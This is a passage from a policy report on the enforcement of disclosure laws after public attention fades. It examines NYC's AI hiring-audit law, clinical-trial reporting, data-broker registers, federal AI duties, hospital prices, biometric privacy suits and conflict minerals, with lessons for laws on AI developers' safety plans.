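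The newspaper study is harder to apply to AI developers, because they are among the most visible companies and dozens of newspapers would still cover them if one stopped. But most of that coverage is about products, money and personalities. If only two or three reporters read the safety plans, a developer is in much the same position as a factory in a county with one newspaper, and one reporter changing jobs could remove most of the scrutiny. The study suggests that compliance would then decline somewhat, even if the office carried on as before.

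The EPA's size also helped it recover quickly in 1983. After the cuts, it still had inspectors and engineers who knew how to build a case and wanted to. A small office that has lost its only two specialists would have to replace them first, and by the time the new ones had learnt the job, the press might have lost interest again.

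## Audits of technology laws that stayed in force

An enforcer's records leave out violations that its staff didn't notice. Outsiders can find some of these by checking whether firms complied, for example by looking for a required document on a company's website. Researchers, auditors and campaigners have done this for several disclosure laws that remain in force. They found many required disclosures missing, but in most cases enforcement had been weak since the law took effect, so it could not have declined much.

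### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city passed it in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias, and must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

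In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how many employers had posted audits or notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the figure could differ for shop or warehouse jobs.

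This 5 per cent is not a compliance rate, because nobody outside the firms knows how many of them the law covered. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. If two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs, and one ranks applicants by score while the other tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than work experience, only the first needs an audit. Applicants cannot tell which bank is which. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision.

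Wright and colleagues call this problem null compliance. A missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided its tool falls outside the definition. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One firm said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, a change that produced no document a researcher could find.

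The audits that employers posted looked suspiciously good. American employment lawyers commonly treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits fell below that line, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market would. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. A bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost much more than the fines for breaking Local Law 144, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. An employer with a bad result may therefore prefer to risk the fines, even if the city enforces the law.

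The state comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, later examined how the city had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff reviewed posted audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The city's reviewers had not followed the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

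The department relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The low number of complaints was therefore very poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

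All 32 companies had posted an audit, so they were probably more compliant than average. The comparison between the city's and the comptroller's reviews leaves out the much larger number of companies that posted nothing. Accounts differ on whether the department could have investigated those companies. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely attempted it. The department could at least have read employers' websites, as the students did.

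The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up its own process for finding violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller found.

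Disclosure under Local Law 144 started low and grew somewhat, even though the department did very little. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find only five companies' results, though Wright and colleagues had already collected audits from 14 employers in a pilot search. By late 2024, more than a hundred audits had been public at some point. Disclosure may have grown because software vendors found it useful to have an audit to show customers.

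Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, has since put Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. It also joined two other city agencies in a statement on enforcing existing laws against companies that use AI, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). WilmerHale's account of Levine's first ten months lists Local Law 144 among the laws he could use but reports no penalty under it. If he does use it, the law will be enforced more strongly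 more than two years after it took effect because voters elected a different mayor.

### Late results from clinical trials

The American duty to report clinical trial results is much older, so it has had more time to fade. Congress imposed it in 2007, after scandals in which drug companies kept unfavourable results from doctors. Sponsors of many drug and device trials must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, normally within a year of collecting the final data on the trial's main question. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not fine anyone for failing to report results until a 2016 rule set out the duty in detail. Enforcement was therefore impossible in practice for most of the law's first decade.

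DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked about 4,200 trials that were legally required to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 41 per cent on time and 23 per cent late. The remaining trials, more than a third, had no results. The median trial took 424 days to report, about two months past the deadline. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018. Drug and device companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they employ people to deal with regulators and need the FDA's approval for their products.

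The 2007 law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for a violation, plus up to $10,000 for each day it continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year past that deadline could owe more than $3.6 million. The FDA issued its first notice in April 2021, more than four years after the rule took effect. By 2024 it had issued only a handful and had fined nobody. It also sends preliminary letters, and some sponsors post their results after receiving one. Still, a handful of notices is very few compared with about 1,500 trials (36 per cent of 4,200).

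Outsiders can measure compliance with this law much better than with Local Law 144, because the registry records most of the facts that determine whether a trial is covered. *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) called for systematic audits, and in 2018 Goldacre's group at Oxford launched a website that lists overdue trials by sponsor and adds up the fines the FDA could have imposed. Anyone can therefore see which sponsors are late, even without news coverage. Yet compliance levelled off a few months after the site appeared. Johnson's workplace-safety study found that publicity about a fine had large effects, but publicity about a missing document seems to have less effect when readers expect no fine.

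Missing results can be lawful. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials without results on the registry more than 395 days after completion. By its count, American law required results from only four of them. That number is too low because it leaves out trials from 2007 to 2017, which a federal court ruled in February 2020 were also covered. But even a large correction would leave most of the missing results lawful.

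Sponsors may also publish results outside the registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials and found that 46 per cent had results on a registry, while 69 per cent had a journal article. The law did not cover all of those trials, so these figures do not measure legal compliance. They suggest that some researchers follow their profession's custom of publishing in journals but neglect the form the government asks for.

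A journalism professor and a former FDA official sued over the exemption for older trials. The judge agreed that the government had misread the law, but the ruling did not require the FDA to fine anyone.

### Data brokers missing from state registers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who have usually never dealt with them. Federal law does not define data brokers, according to CyberScoop, but Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require them to register with the state. In June 2025 two privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the registers to find brokers that had registered in one state but not another. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* describes a combined database of more than 750 brokers from five registers, including both an old and a current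 one from California.

The groups' letter to Vermont's authorities (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025)) gives the size of each register and a total of 750 brokers. EFF reports that 291 were missing from California's, which is 750 minus the 459 on the current register. The same subtraction gives the gaps for the other states:

| State | Brokers on the register | Brokers found only on other registers |
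|---|---|---|
| California (current register) | 459 | 291 |
| Vermont | 441 | 309 |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 |
| Texas | 226 | 524 |

These gaps are upper limits on the number of known brokers that should have registered and didn't. The method assumes every broker had to register in all four states, but the states define brokers differently, and a firm may not do the relevant business in each one. The total of 750 also draws on California's old register and, according to a parallel letter to California (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025)), on expired registrations in Vermont, so some of the missing brokers may have closed or stopped selling data. But the comparison cannot detect a broker that registered nowhere.

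Both letters said that the findings "could indicate a systematic failure of compliance" and asked for further investigation, which is about as much as the figures support. An enforcer could start by asking each of the 291 firms why it had not registered in California. Two charities identified these firms before the states did, although the states had only to compare public lists to find them.

In 2018, Vermont passed the first law creating a register of this kind, soon after the scandal over Facebook data and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. California followed a year later. Enforcement in California was stronger by the mid-2020s than in those first years, the opposite of what Downs's model would predict if it applied directly. The state's privacy agency took over the register in 2024, began a sweep for unregistered brokers late that year, and has since fined a series of firms,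 mostly between $30,000 and $65,000 each.

Money probably helped. California raised its annual registration fee to $6,600 for 2025, and the fees go into a fund for the registry. If all 459 brokers on the current register paid, the fees would total about $3 million a year. Each unregistered broker the agency finds adds to this income, so the agency has a reason to keep looking even if reporters lose interest. The arrangement resembles the self-reinforcing feedback that Patashnik and Weaver recommend looking for in a new policy.

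### The federal government's own AI duties

Governments can also neglect laws that apply to themselves. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined federal duties on AI set by two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided these duties into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that officials had carried them out.

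The researchers could verify that only 12 of the 45 requirements, or 27 per cent, had been met. Officials had failed to meet seven, and public evidence did not show whether they had met the other 26. (The paper's text gives 11 verified requirements, and one of its tables swaps the headings for requirements met and not met. The figures used here match the percentages for all three laws and add up to 45.) An agency might have carried out some of the 26 without publishing anything, so the study doesn't prove that most of the requirements went unmet.

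The government had met none of the four requirements in the Act that had deadlines, which included an estimate of how many AI staff each agency needed and government-wide guidance on buying AI. Compliance with the two executive orders was better, though some of the work they required was finished more than a year late. One might expect the opposite if a statute binds officials more firmly than a president's order.

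Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at two duties to publish documents. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for dealing with AI. Five of the 41 agencies that seemed likely to be covered had done so by November 2022, eighteen months after the deadline. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. By contrast, the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, along with four regulatory actions it planned to take.

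The 2020 order required agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI. Of 220 agencies, 168 had published no inventory, either on their own or as part of a parent department's. Many of these were small and may have had nothing to report, but 78 of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees had also published none. Even among large agencies with known uses of AI, nearly half had published no inventory.

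The orders did not list the agencies they covered, and guidance on the inventories did not explain whether an agency with no AI had to report that. The researchers asked a member of the committee responsible for the 2019 order which agencies had to produce a plan, but received no answer. As in New York, this uncertainty let organisations decide that they were not covered and made it hard for anyone else to challenge that decision.

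Implementation later improved. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* covers newer duties at 266 agencies, which had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with the government's AI rules. Using public data up to October 2024, it found that agencies implemented these duties markedly better than the earlier requirements. The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's guidance in 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and the inventories. These duties therefore survived a change of party, which Lewis's study found greatly raised the risk that an agency would close.

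Attention may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just after the first study's main searches ended, and AI soon drew much more attention in Washington. But the new duties also came with clearer instructions and a named person in each agency to carry them out. The two studies covered different requirements and cannot separate these causes. Simple neglect of an old law seems a poor explanation for the failures of 2022, since some of the duties were less than two years old at the time.

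### Fines for hospitals that do not publish prices

Enforcement of hospital price disclosure grew. Since January 2021, American hospitals have had to publish their prices online, including the rates they negotiate with insurers. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, enforces the rule and can fine a hospital up to $5,500 a day, or about $2 million a year.

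According to America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association, CMS first warns a hospital and usually gives it 90 days to correct the problem. If the hospital doesn't, CMS can ask for a corrective plan, due within 45 days, and can fine the hospital if it does not complete the work.

CMS fined no hospitals in the first year of the price-disclosure rule. It imposed the first penalties in June 2022 and had fined 24 hospitals by early April 2025, seven of them that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *6 hospitals fined for alleged price transparency violations* (2025). By 5 June the total was 27, Becker's Hospital Review's *2 hospitals fined for price transparency violations* (2025) reports. CMS had therefore imposed ten fines in about five months, compared with 17 in the previous two and a half years.

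President Trump signed an executive order on price disclosure in late February 2025, which may have encouraged officials. But CMS had already imposed at least three of that year's fines by then, so part of the increase came from earlier cases. Because the process takes months, some of the fines in early 2025 must have followed warnings sent under President Biden.

The fines follow a simple formula. Arkansas Methodist Medical Center, with 114 beds, was fined $309,738 for 247 days, or $11 per bed per day. A 38-bed Louisiana hospital was fined at the same rate. The formula leaves little to dispute once CMS has established that a file is missing or incomplete, and it may help a small staff handle more cases.

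Then the fines almost stopped. The total was 28 in June 2026, only one more than a year earlier. Forvis Mazars (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, dates the extra fine to 2 June. CMS was still sending warnings, and Forvis Mazars concludes that many hospitals were correcting their files after receiving one. A hospital consultant quoted by Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) thinks warnings give hospitals that want to comply a chance to do so.

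This is plausible, but a regulator that had become reluctant to fine anyone might also send many warnings and impose one fine a year. Checking whether the hospitals that received warnings corrected their files would distinguish the two explanations. CMS makes this easier by regularly publishing its enforcement actions in *Hospital Price Transparency Enforcement Activities and Outcomes* (2025). No comparable public record exists for Local Law 144, and even the comptroller had incomplete complaint files.

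The record of fines also shows that an early audit can easily mislead. Someone who examined the hospital rule in spring 2022 would have found more than a year of warnings and no fines, and might have dismissed the rule as symbolic. The comptroller's audit of Local Law 144 likewise covered only the law's first two years.

### Weak from the start

Nobody polled the public about most of these subjects, so the dates of peak attention below are estimates based on the events that led to each law or brought it back into the news.

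| Law or duty | When attention probably peaked | Early enforcement | Later enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | 2023, when it took effect | Depended on complaints that rarely arrived | Larger and more active department from 2026 |
| Clinical trial results | 2004–2007, during the scandals over hidden results | No fines possible before 2017 | First notice in 2021, no fines by 2024 |
| Data-broker registers | 2018, after Cambridge Analytica | Little | Regular fines in California from 2024 |
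| Federal AI duties | After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | Most requirements unverified in 2022 | Better by 2024 |
| Hospital prices | 2019–2021, and again in 2025 | Warnings only until June 2022 | Ten fines in early 2025, then one in a year |

None of these laws clearly went from strong to weak enforcement because the public lost interest. Under the test set out at the beginning, which requires evidence of early activity, most are closer to "never enforced" than to "faded." The drop in hospital fines after June 2025 comes closest to a decline, but the White House was still promoting price disclosure at the time.

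The clinical trial law still gives Downs some support. Attention was high when Congress passed it and had fallen by the time the FDA could impose fines. If the rule had been ready in 2008, officials might have used it while the scandals were fresh. A long delay between a law and its rules can therefore result in a law that is never enforced, because attention fades in the meantime. Local Law 144 was also delayed, but only by about eighteen months, and public interest in AI was higher in July 2023 than when the city passed the law.

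The other laws were weak at first for more ordinary reasons. Officials lacked staff who understood the subject, or nobody had settled who was covered. Such problems can ease with time. California found a source of money, New York hired technical staff, and federal agencies eventually received clearer instructions. An AI law that starts badly might therefore improve, as long as it is still in force and someone in office wants to use it.

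### How the choice of cases affects the results

People tend to audit laws they already suspect of failing, and a report of missing documents attracts more notice than one that finds everything in order. Suppose that 100 disclosure laws exist and 20 are badly enforced. Researchers audit 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, and publish a report on each. Anyone who generalised from the 14 reports would conclude that about 71 per cent of disclosure laws are badly enforced, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

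Adding the hospital rule doesn't solve this problem, because it was picked for the opposite reason. Adding cases with unusually heavy consequences, such as biometric privacy, or unusually well-organised opponents, such as conflict minerals, would not make the sample representative either. The audits can show how enforcement fails and what sometimes repairs it, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it fails.

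There is also a bias in the other direction, because an audit requires someone who still remembers the law and thinks it worth checking. A nearby university supplied 155 students for the audit of Local Law 144, and doctors had reason to check trial reporting because they needed the missing results. A disclosure law that everyone has forgotten will probably never be audited, so the worst cases of fading are likely to be missing from the literature.

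Audits can also affect the laws they examine. The comptroller's report led to promises of better complaint handling, and the data-broker study gave state officials a list of firms to contact. These laws may therefore work better in later years than similar laws that nobody audited. For the same reason, a developer covered by an AI law has more to fear from a researcher who checks the safety plans every year than from one who writes a single report when the law is new.

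## Similar laws with different enforcers

The audited laws differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which features keep a law working. Biometric privacy laws allow a closer comparison. Illinois, Texas and Washington all regulate how companies collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data, but Illinois lets people sue companies that violate its law, while Texas and Washington leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

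### Three biometric privacy laws

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and people worried about who might buy its database. Before a company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing, give the purpose and the storage period, and get written consent. If it doesn't, the person can sue for $1,000, or for $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless.

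Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent. Its attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Claims Journal's *Meta to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Facial Recognition Data Lawsuit* (2024). Washington's later law rules out private lawsuits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017).

| Year | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
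| 2008 | Illinois | Legislature passes the act |
| 2009 | Texas | Act takes its present form |
| 2015 | Illinois | First class action, against Facebook |
| 2016 | Illinois | Court approves the first class settlement |
| 2017 | Washington | Legislature passes the act |
| 2019 | Illinois | State supreme court rules that plaintiffs need not show actual harm |
| 2020 | Illinois | Facebook agrees to pay $650 million |
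| 2022 | Texas | Attorney general brings the first suit, against Facebook's owner, Meta |
| 2023 | Illinois | State supreme court treats every scan as a separate violation |
| 2024 | Texas | Meta agrees to pay $1.4 billion |
| 2024 | Illinois | Legislature limits each person to one recovery |
| 2025 | Texas | Google agrees to pay $1.375 billion over biometric and other privacy claims |

The Illinois act lay unused for seven years, even though anyone affected could have sued. Insler's *How to Ride the Litigation Rollercoaster* reports that in December 2015 a federal court in Chicago wrote that it knew of no judicial interpretation of the act. One reason is that few companies were collecting biometric data in 2008. Lincoln Daily News' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois' strongest-in-nation biometric* notes that the technology became widespread only after the law passed.

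*A Bad Match* (U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, 2021), a business group's paper against the act, counts nine class actions in 2016, 69 in 2017, 79 in 2018 and close to 300 in 2019. No event comparable to the first Earth Day drew public attention to fingerprints in 2017, but a court had approved the first class settlement the year before, which showed lawyers that a case could pay. The jump in 2019 followed the ruling that plaintiffs did not have to show harm. Private enforcement in Illinois therefore seems to have depended more on money than on public attention. This helps enforcement continue if attention fades, but it also means that a right to sue may go unused until someone has shown that it pays.

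### Why Texas could still sue

Texas brought no case under its act for 13 years. Hunton's *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for Record $1.4 Billion* reports that the suit against Meta was the first. It concerned a Facebook feature that recognised faces in users' photographs and suggested names for them. Meta agreed to pay the $1.4 billion over five years and did not admit wrongdoing, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The period without a case may have been longer. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates the act to 2001, apparently because an earlier version was in another part of the Texas code.

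A dormant law can still be used to penalize past conduct. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face-recognition system, and Texas sued in February 2022. Because the Texas act was still in force, the attorney general could seek penalties for what Facebook had done while nobody was enforcing it. If Texas had repealed the act in 2015 and passed a new one in 2022, the new act would normally have applied only to later conduct, and Facebook had already removed the feature by then.

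Two things made the revival easier. Plaintiffs in Illinois had already won $650 million over the same feature, which showed Texas officials that the claim was valuable. The state's legal team also included Keller Postman, a private firm that represents plaintiffs. Bednar warned that a neglected office may have no staff who know how to use the law, and hiring outside lawyers partly solves that problem. Such hiring works best where the potential penalties are large, because private firms often take these cases for a share of the money.

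The act did little for Texans while it went unenforced. The state accused Facebook of capturing biometric data "billions of times" without consent. The remote chance of enforcement had evidently not changed the company's conduct, even though the possible penalties were far larger than under most disclosure laws.

Nobody knows how often officials revive dormant laws. The Texas act is well known because the state's attorney general enforced it, and a similar law that no official ever enforced would attract no attention. Neither the Texas nor the Illinois act had faded by the earlier test, since nobody had enforced them at the start.

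### What separates the three states besides the right to sue

Washington's lack of a comparable settlement is weak evidence that attorneys general neglect such laws, because its law imposes weaker duties. Under Washington State Legislature's *Enrollment, disclosure, and retention of biometric identifiers*, a company can comply by giving notice, getting consent or providing a way to prevent later commercial use. The act also excludes data generated from photographs from its definition of biometric data, so a case like the one Texas brought against Meta would probably have failed there.

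The three states also differ in the age of their laws, the size of the penalties and the ambitions of their attorneys general. With only three cases, any of these differences could explain the results just as well as the right to sue. Washington's legislators did include a private right to sue in a 2023 health-data law. DataGuidance says that law may be one of the most significant American privacy laws of recent years.

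Illinois and Texas differ most clearly in which companies were sued. Texas won more from Meta than the Illinois plaintiffs did, but it pursued a few very large companies. Private lawyers in Illinois have filed more than 2,000 suits since 2018, according to Legal Dive, and the defendants have included tanning salons and a locker-rental company. Private suits can therefore reach small companies that an attorney general would be unlikely to spend months on. That advantage mostly disappears if a law covers only about ten large developers, because one determined attorney general could pursue them all.

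### Private suits under a hostile government

A more important reason to allow private suits may be that an unsympathetic government can't easily stop them. The political scientist Sean Farhang traced how American legislators came to see private suits this way. In *Litigation and Reform* (2011), he reports that people and organisations filed more than 1.6 million suits to enforce federal laws in the preceding decade, and private parties conducted about 97 per cent of them.

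In 1964, supporters of civil rights originally proposed an agency that could order employers to stop discriminating. Conservative Republicans, whose votes they needed, removed the agency's power to issue orders and let victims of job discrimination sue instead. The supporters thought this gutted the law, but they secured a rule that courts could make a losing employer pay the winner's lawyers. In the first half of the 1970s, job-discrimination suits rose from about 400 a year to about 4,000. Democrats in Congress, who increasingly distrusted Republican presidents to enforce new laws, then put similar provisions into many other statutes.

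Reagan's first term tested the arrangement. While his appointees cut inspections, penalties and staff, the rate of private suits under federal statutes rose by 63 per cent and the number under environmental statutes by 82 per cent. Wood found that the Environmental Protection Agency's clean-air enforcement fell in the same years, after the budget cut.

Farhang counts lawsuits, so he does not show that companies complied as well as before. Private suits had also increased for much of the 1970s, and lawyers might have filed many of the later ones under any president. The rate was roughly flat under Jimmy Carter, though, which makes it more plausible that the later suits were partly making up for weaker government enforcement.

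The administration tried to reduce the incentive to sue. A bill drafted in 1981 would have limited lawyers' fees in cases against the federal government, but no member of Congress would sponsor it. A revised version died in a Senate committee in 1984. Reagan's attorney general had warned that people would see an attack on fees as an attack on civil rights or the environment, and small businesses wanted to keep their own right to recover fees from the government. By then private enforcement benefited for-profit law firms as well as campaigners, so its opponents faced the kind of organised support that Patashnik expects around a lasting reform.

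Some scholars think that opponents of private enforcement succeeded later. The Supreme Court began restricting fees and damages in the mid-1980s, and Congress curbed securities suits in 1995 and prisoners' suits in 1996. Farhang considers these changes marginal because so many private suits continued. In *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, Sant'Ambrogio (2018) agrees that private enforcement is especially valuable when presidents use their control of agencies to undo laws they cannot repeal.

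A right to sue may achieve little on its own. Farhang notes that the civil rights laws passed after the Civil War relied on private suits but did not make losing defendants pay the winner's lawyers, and they went largely unenforced. The same could easily happen with a law on AI safety plans. A missing plan does not injure anyone in particular, so few people would pay a lawyer to sue over it unless the law awarded plaintiffs a fixed sum for each violation or made the developer pay their legal costs.

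### The costs of private suits

The main complaint about the Illinois act is that it rewards people for suing over technical violations. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the 2019 case on harm, a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice and consent. She did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the print. The Chamber paper calls the act a "litigation magnet" that has produced more abuse than protection. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, objects that a law intended to protect consumers has been used mostly against businesses in Illinois, many of which had only installed fingerprint clocks to record workers' hours.

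Supporters of the act have good answers to some of these criticisms. People can't change their fingerprints after a leak, so a law that let them sue only after a theft would help them too late. The Illinois Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Rosenbach* and added that compliance should not be difficult. A company can avoid the suits by asking for a signature before it takes a fingerprint. Lincoln Daily News reported that backers also dismissed the warnings of ruined businesses as "fear mongering".

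The size of the possible damages was harder to defend. In 2023 the court ruled that a company broke the law again with every scan. A worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year makes 500 scans a year. At $1,000 per scan, she could claim $2.5 million over the five years in which she can sue. Judges could award less, but the threat gave companies a strong reason to settle even weak claims.

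The court invited legislators to reconsider the damages, and in 2024 they limited each person to one recovery from a company for repeated scans of the same kind. The worker's maximum claim fell from $2.5 million to $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Taft (2024) reports that the change had bipartisan support in the state Senate. In *Illinois biometric data law a threat to businesses*, the Illinois Policy Institute complains that litigation continues despite the reforms and still wants legislators to change or repeal the act.

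Private suits protected the Illinois act from neglect but also gave its opponents something to complain about, while the unused Texas act had not bothered anyone enough to prompt a campaign against it. By the earlier calculation of competing risks, a right to sue helps a law last if it lowers the yearly fading rate by more than it raises the yearly repeal rate. Suppose, using invented rates, that it cuts fading from 0.08 to 0.02 and raises repeal from 0.02 to 0.05. The chance that the law is still working after ten years then rises from 37 to about 50 per cent. Illinois has so far only weakened its act, through an amendment sixteen years after it passed, and people can still sue.

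### Conflict minerals after 2017

Researchers can use the conflict-minerals rule to compare companies' behaviour before and after a regulator openly relaxed enforcement. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to make listed companies report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company first makes a reasonable inquiry into where its minerals came from. If they may have come from the region, it must usually investigate its supply chain in more detail (due diligence) and file a fuller report. Companies may still buy minerals that finance a militia, as long as they disclose what they find.

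After a court had struck down part of the rule, SEC staff announced in April 2017 that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped due diligence and the fuller report. This was announced nonenforcement of part of the rule, since companies still had to make the first inquiry and file the result. GAO has reviewed the filings for years:

| Filing year | Companies that filed | Share that reported whether their minerals came from the region |
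|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% |
| 2015 | – | 49% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | – |

The counts for 2014 and 2022 come from *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. FineScale Modeler's *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance* gives the 2018 figures, and GAO's *Insights from Company Disclosures and Agency Actions* gives the figures for the first two years of reporting.

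The number of companies filing fell by about 51 a year from 2014 to 2018 and by 28 a year over the next four years. The decline began before the SEC's announcement and slowed afterwards. The share of companies that could say where their minerals came from changed little after 2015. GAO sampled 100 filings in 2023, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a difference between 49 and 56 per cent could be due to chance.

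Due diligence is the most informative measure, because the SEC staff had said they would not enforce it. In 2018, a year after that announcement, 94 per cent of the companies required to conduct due diligence still reported doing so. This is strong evidence that most of them did not stop as soon as enforcement became less likely.

These percentages cover only companies that filed, so they miss any that stopped complying entirely. GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, its report on the 2022 filings, says some people in the industry believed that companies were filing incomplete reports, or none, because they did not expect the SEC to act. The number of filers fell by 112 between 2018 and 2022. SEC officials suggested that mergers and changes in companies' business could explain the fall in filings, according to Mondaq's *GAO Reports on Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2022*. Even if all 112 companies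 had broken the rule, they would have been only a tenth of the 2018 total, although new filers may have hidden further losses. Filings rose in 2023 for the first time since 2014, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

Companies had other reasons to keep filing. They had already set up questionnaires and tracing systems, some of their customers wanted the information, and the European Union's own conflict-minerals rules took effect in 2021. SEC staff also told GAO that companies that failed to file could still face enforcement. No comparable group of companies was unaffected by the announcement, so nobody can separate these influences or say how many companies would have filed without it.

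The filings often contained little useful information. Mining Weekly's *Some US companies still failing to meet conflict minerals rules, GAO says* reports that 53 per cent of the companies that did due diligence for their 2022 filings could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. None of the companies in GAO's sample of 2023 filings certified their minerals as conflict-free, according to International Trade Today's *GAO Report Conflict Minerals Law Hasn't Worked as Intended* (2024). GAO also found that the rule had not reduced violence in Congo, though the SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. Weak enforcement can't explain most of this, since many companies couldn't trace their minerals before 2017 either.

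### Who uses the information

Whether anyone relies on disclosures is also central to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002), which examines why some disclosure systems improve and others decay. The study looks at five American systems and one failed attempt to create a national system. It measures improvement by whether more people used the information, whether it became more accurate, and whether it covered more of the problem. It starts from much the same ideas as Downs and Olson, which suggest that disclosure systems will decay.

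Yet some disclosure systems improved for decades. In 1975 Congress narrowly passed a law, despite the industry's opposition, that made banks disclose where they made housing loans. At first the data were crude, and people had to ask for them at the bank. Then in 1977 Congress told regulators to consider how well a bank had served its local area when it applied to merge. Community groups could now use the data to oppose a merger, so banks had a reason to negotiate with them. In 1989 these groups helped persuade Congress to add applicants' race, sex and income to the data.

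Disclosure by trade unions was much less successful. After hearings on corruption, Congress required unions in 1959 to report their finances so that members could spot misuse of their dues. Members had to visit a government office or pay by the page for copies, and few organised groups within unions were independent enough of the leadership to study the reports for them. In 1997 the Labor Department answered 8,000 requests, although the law covered 13 million members. GAO estimated in 2000 that a quarter of unions were delinquent each year. Legal powers alone were evidently not enough, since Fung and colleagues describe the law's enforcement provisions as relatively strong.

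Fung and colleagues thought the union disclosure system was unlikely to improve. But in 2003 the Labor Department, under a Republican administration that the main unions had opposed, required larger unions to itemise much more of their spending. The unions' political opponents revived the system without the user support that Fung and colleagues considered essential. Officials can therefore use a dormant disclosure law against organisations they dislike, which may help or harm the law's original purpose.

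Fung and colleagues conclude that a disclosure system is more likely to last if organised groups speak for its users, if people can understand and compare the information, and if some of the disclosing organisations benefit. AI safety plans may not easily meet the second condition. Investors can compare profits in dollars, and neighbours can compare factories by pounds of toxic chemicals released, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how safe a developer's plan is. An insurer or a large customer would need experts to compare two plans.

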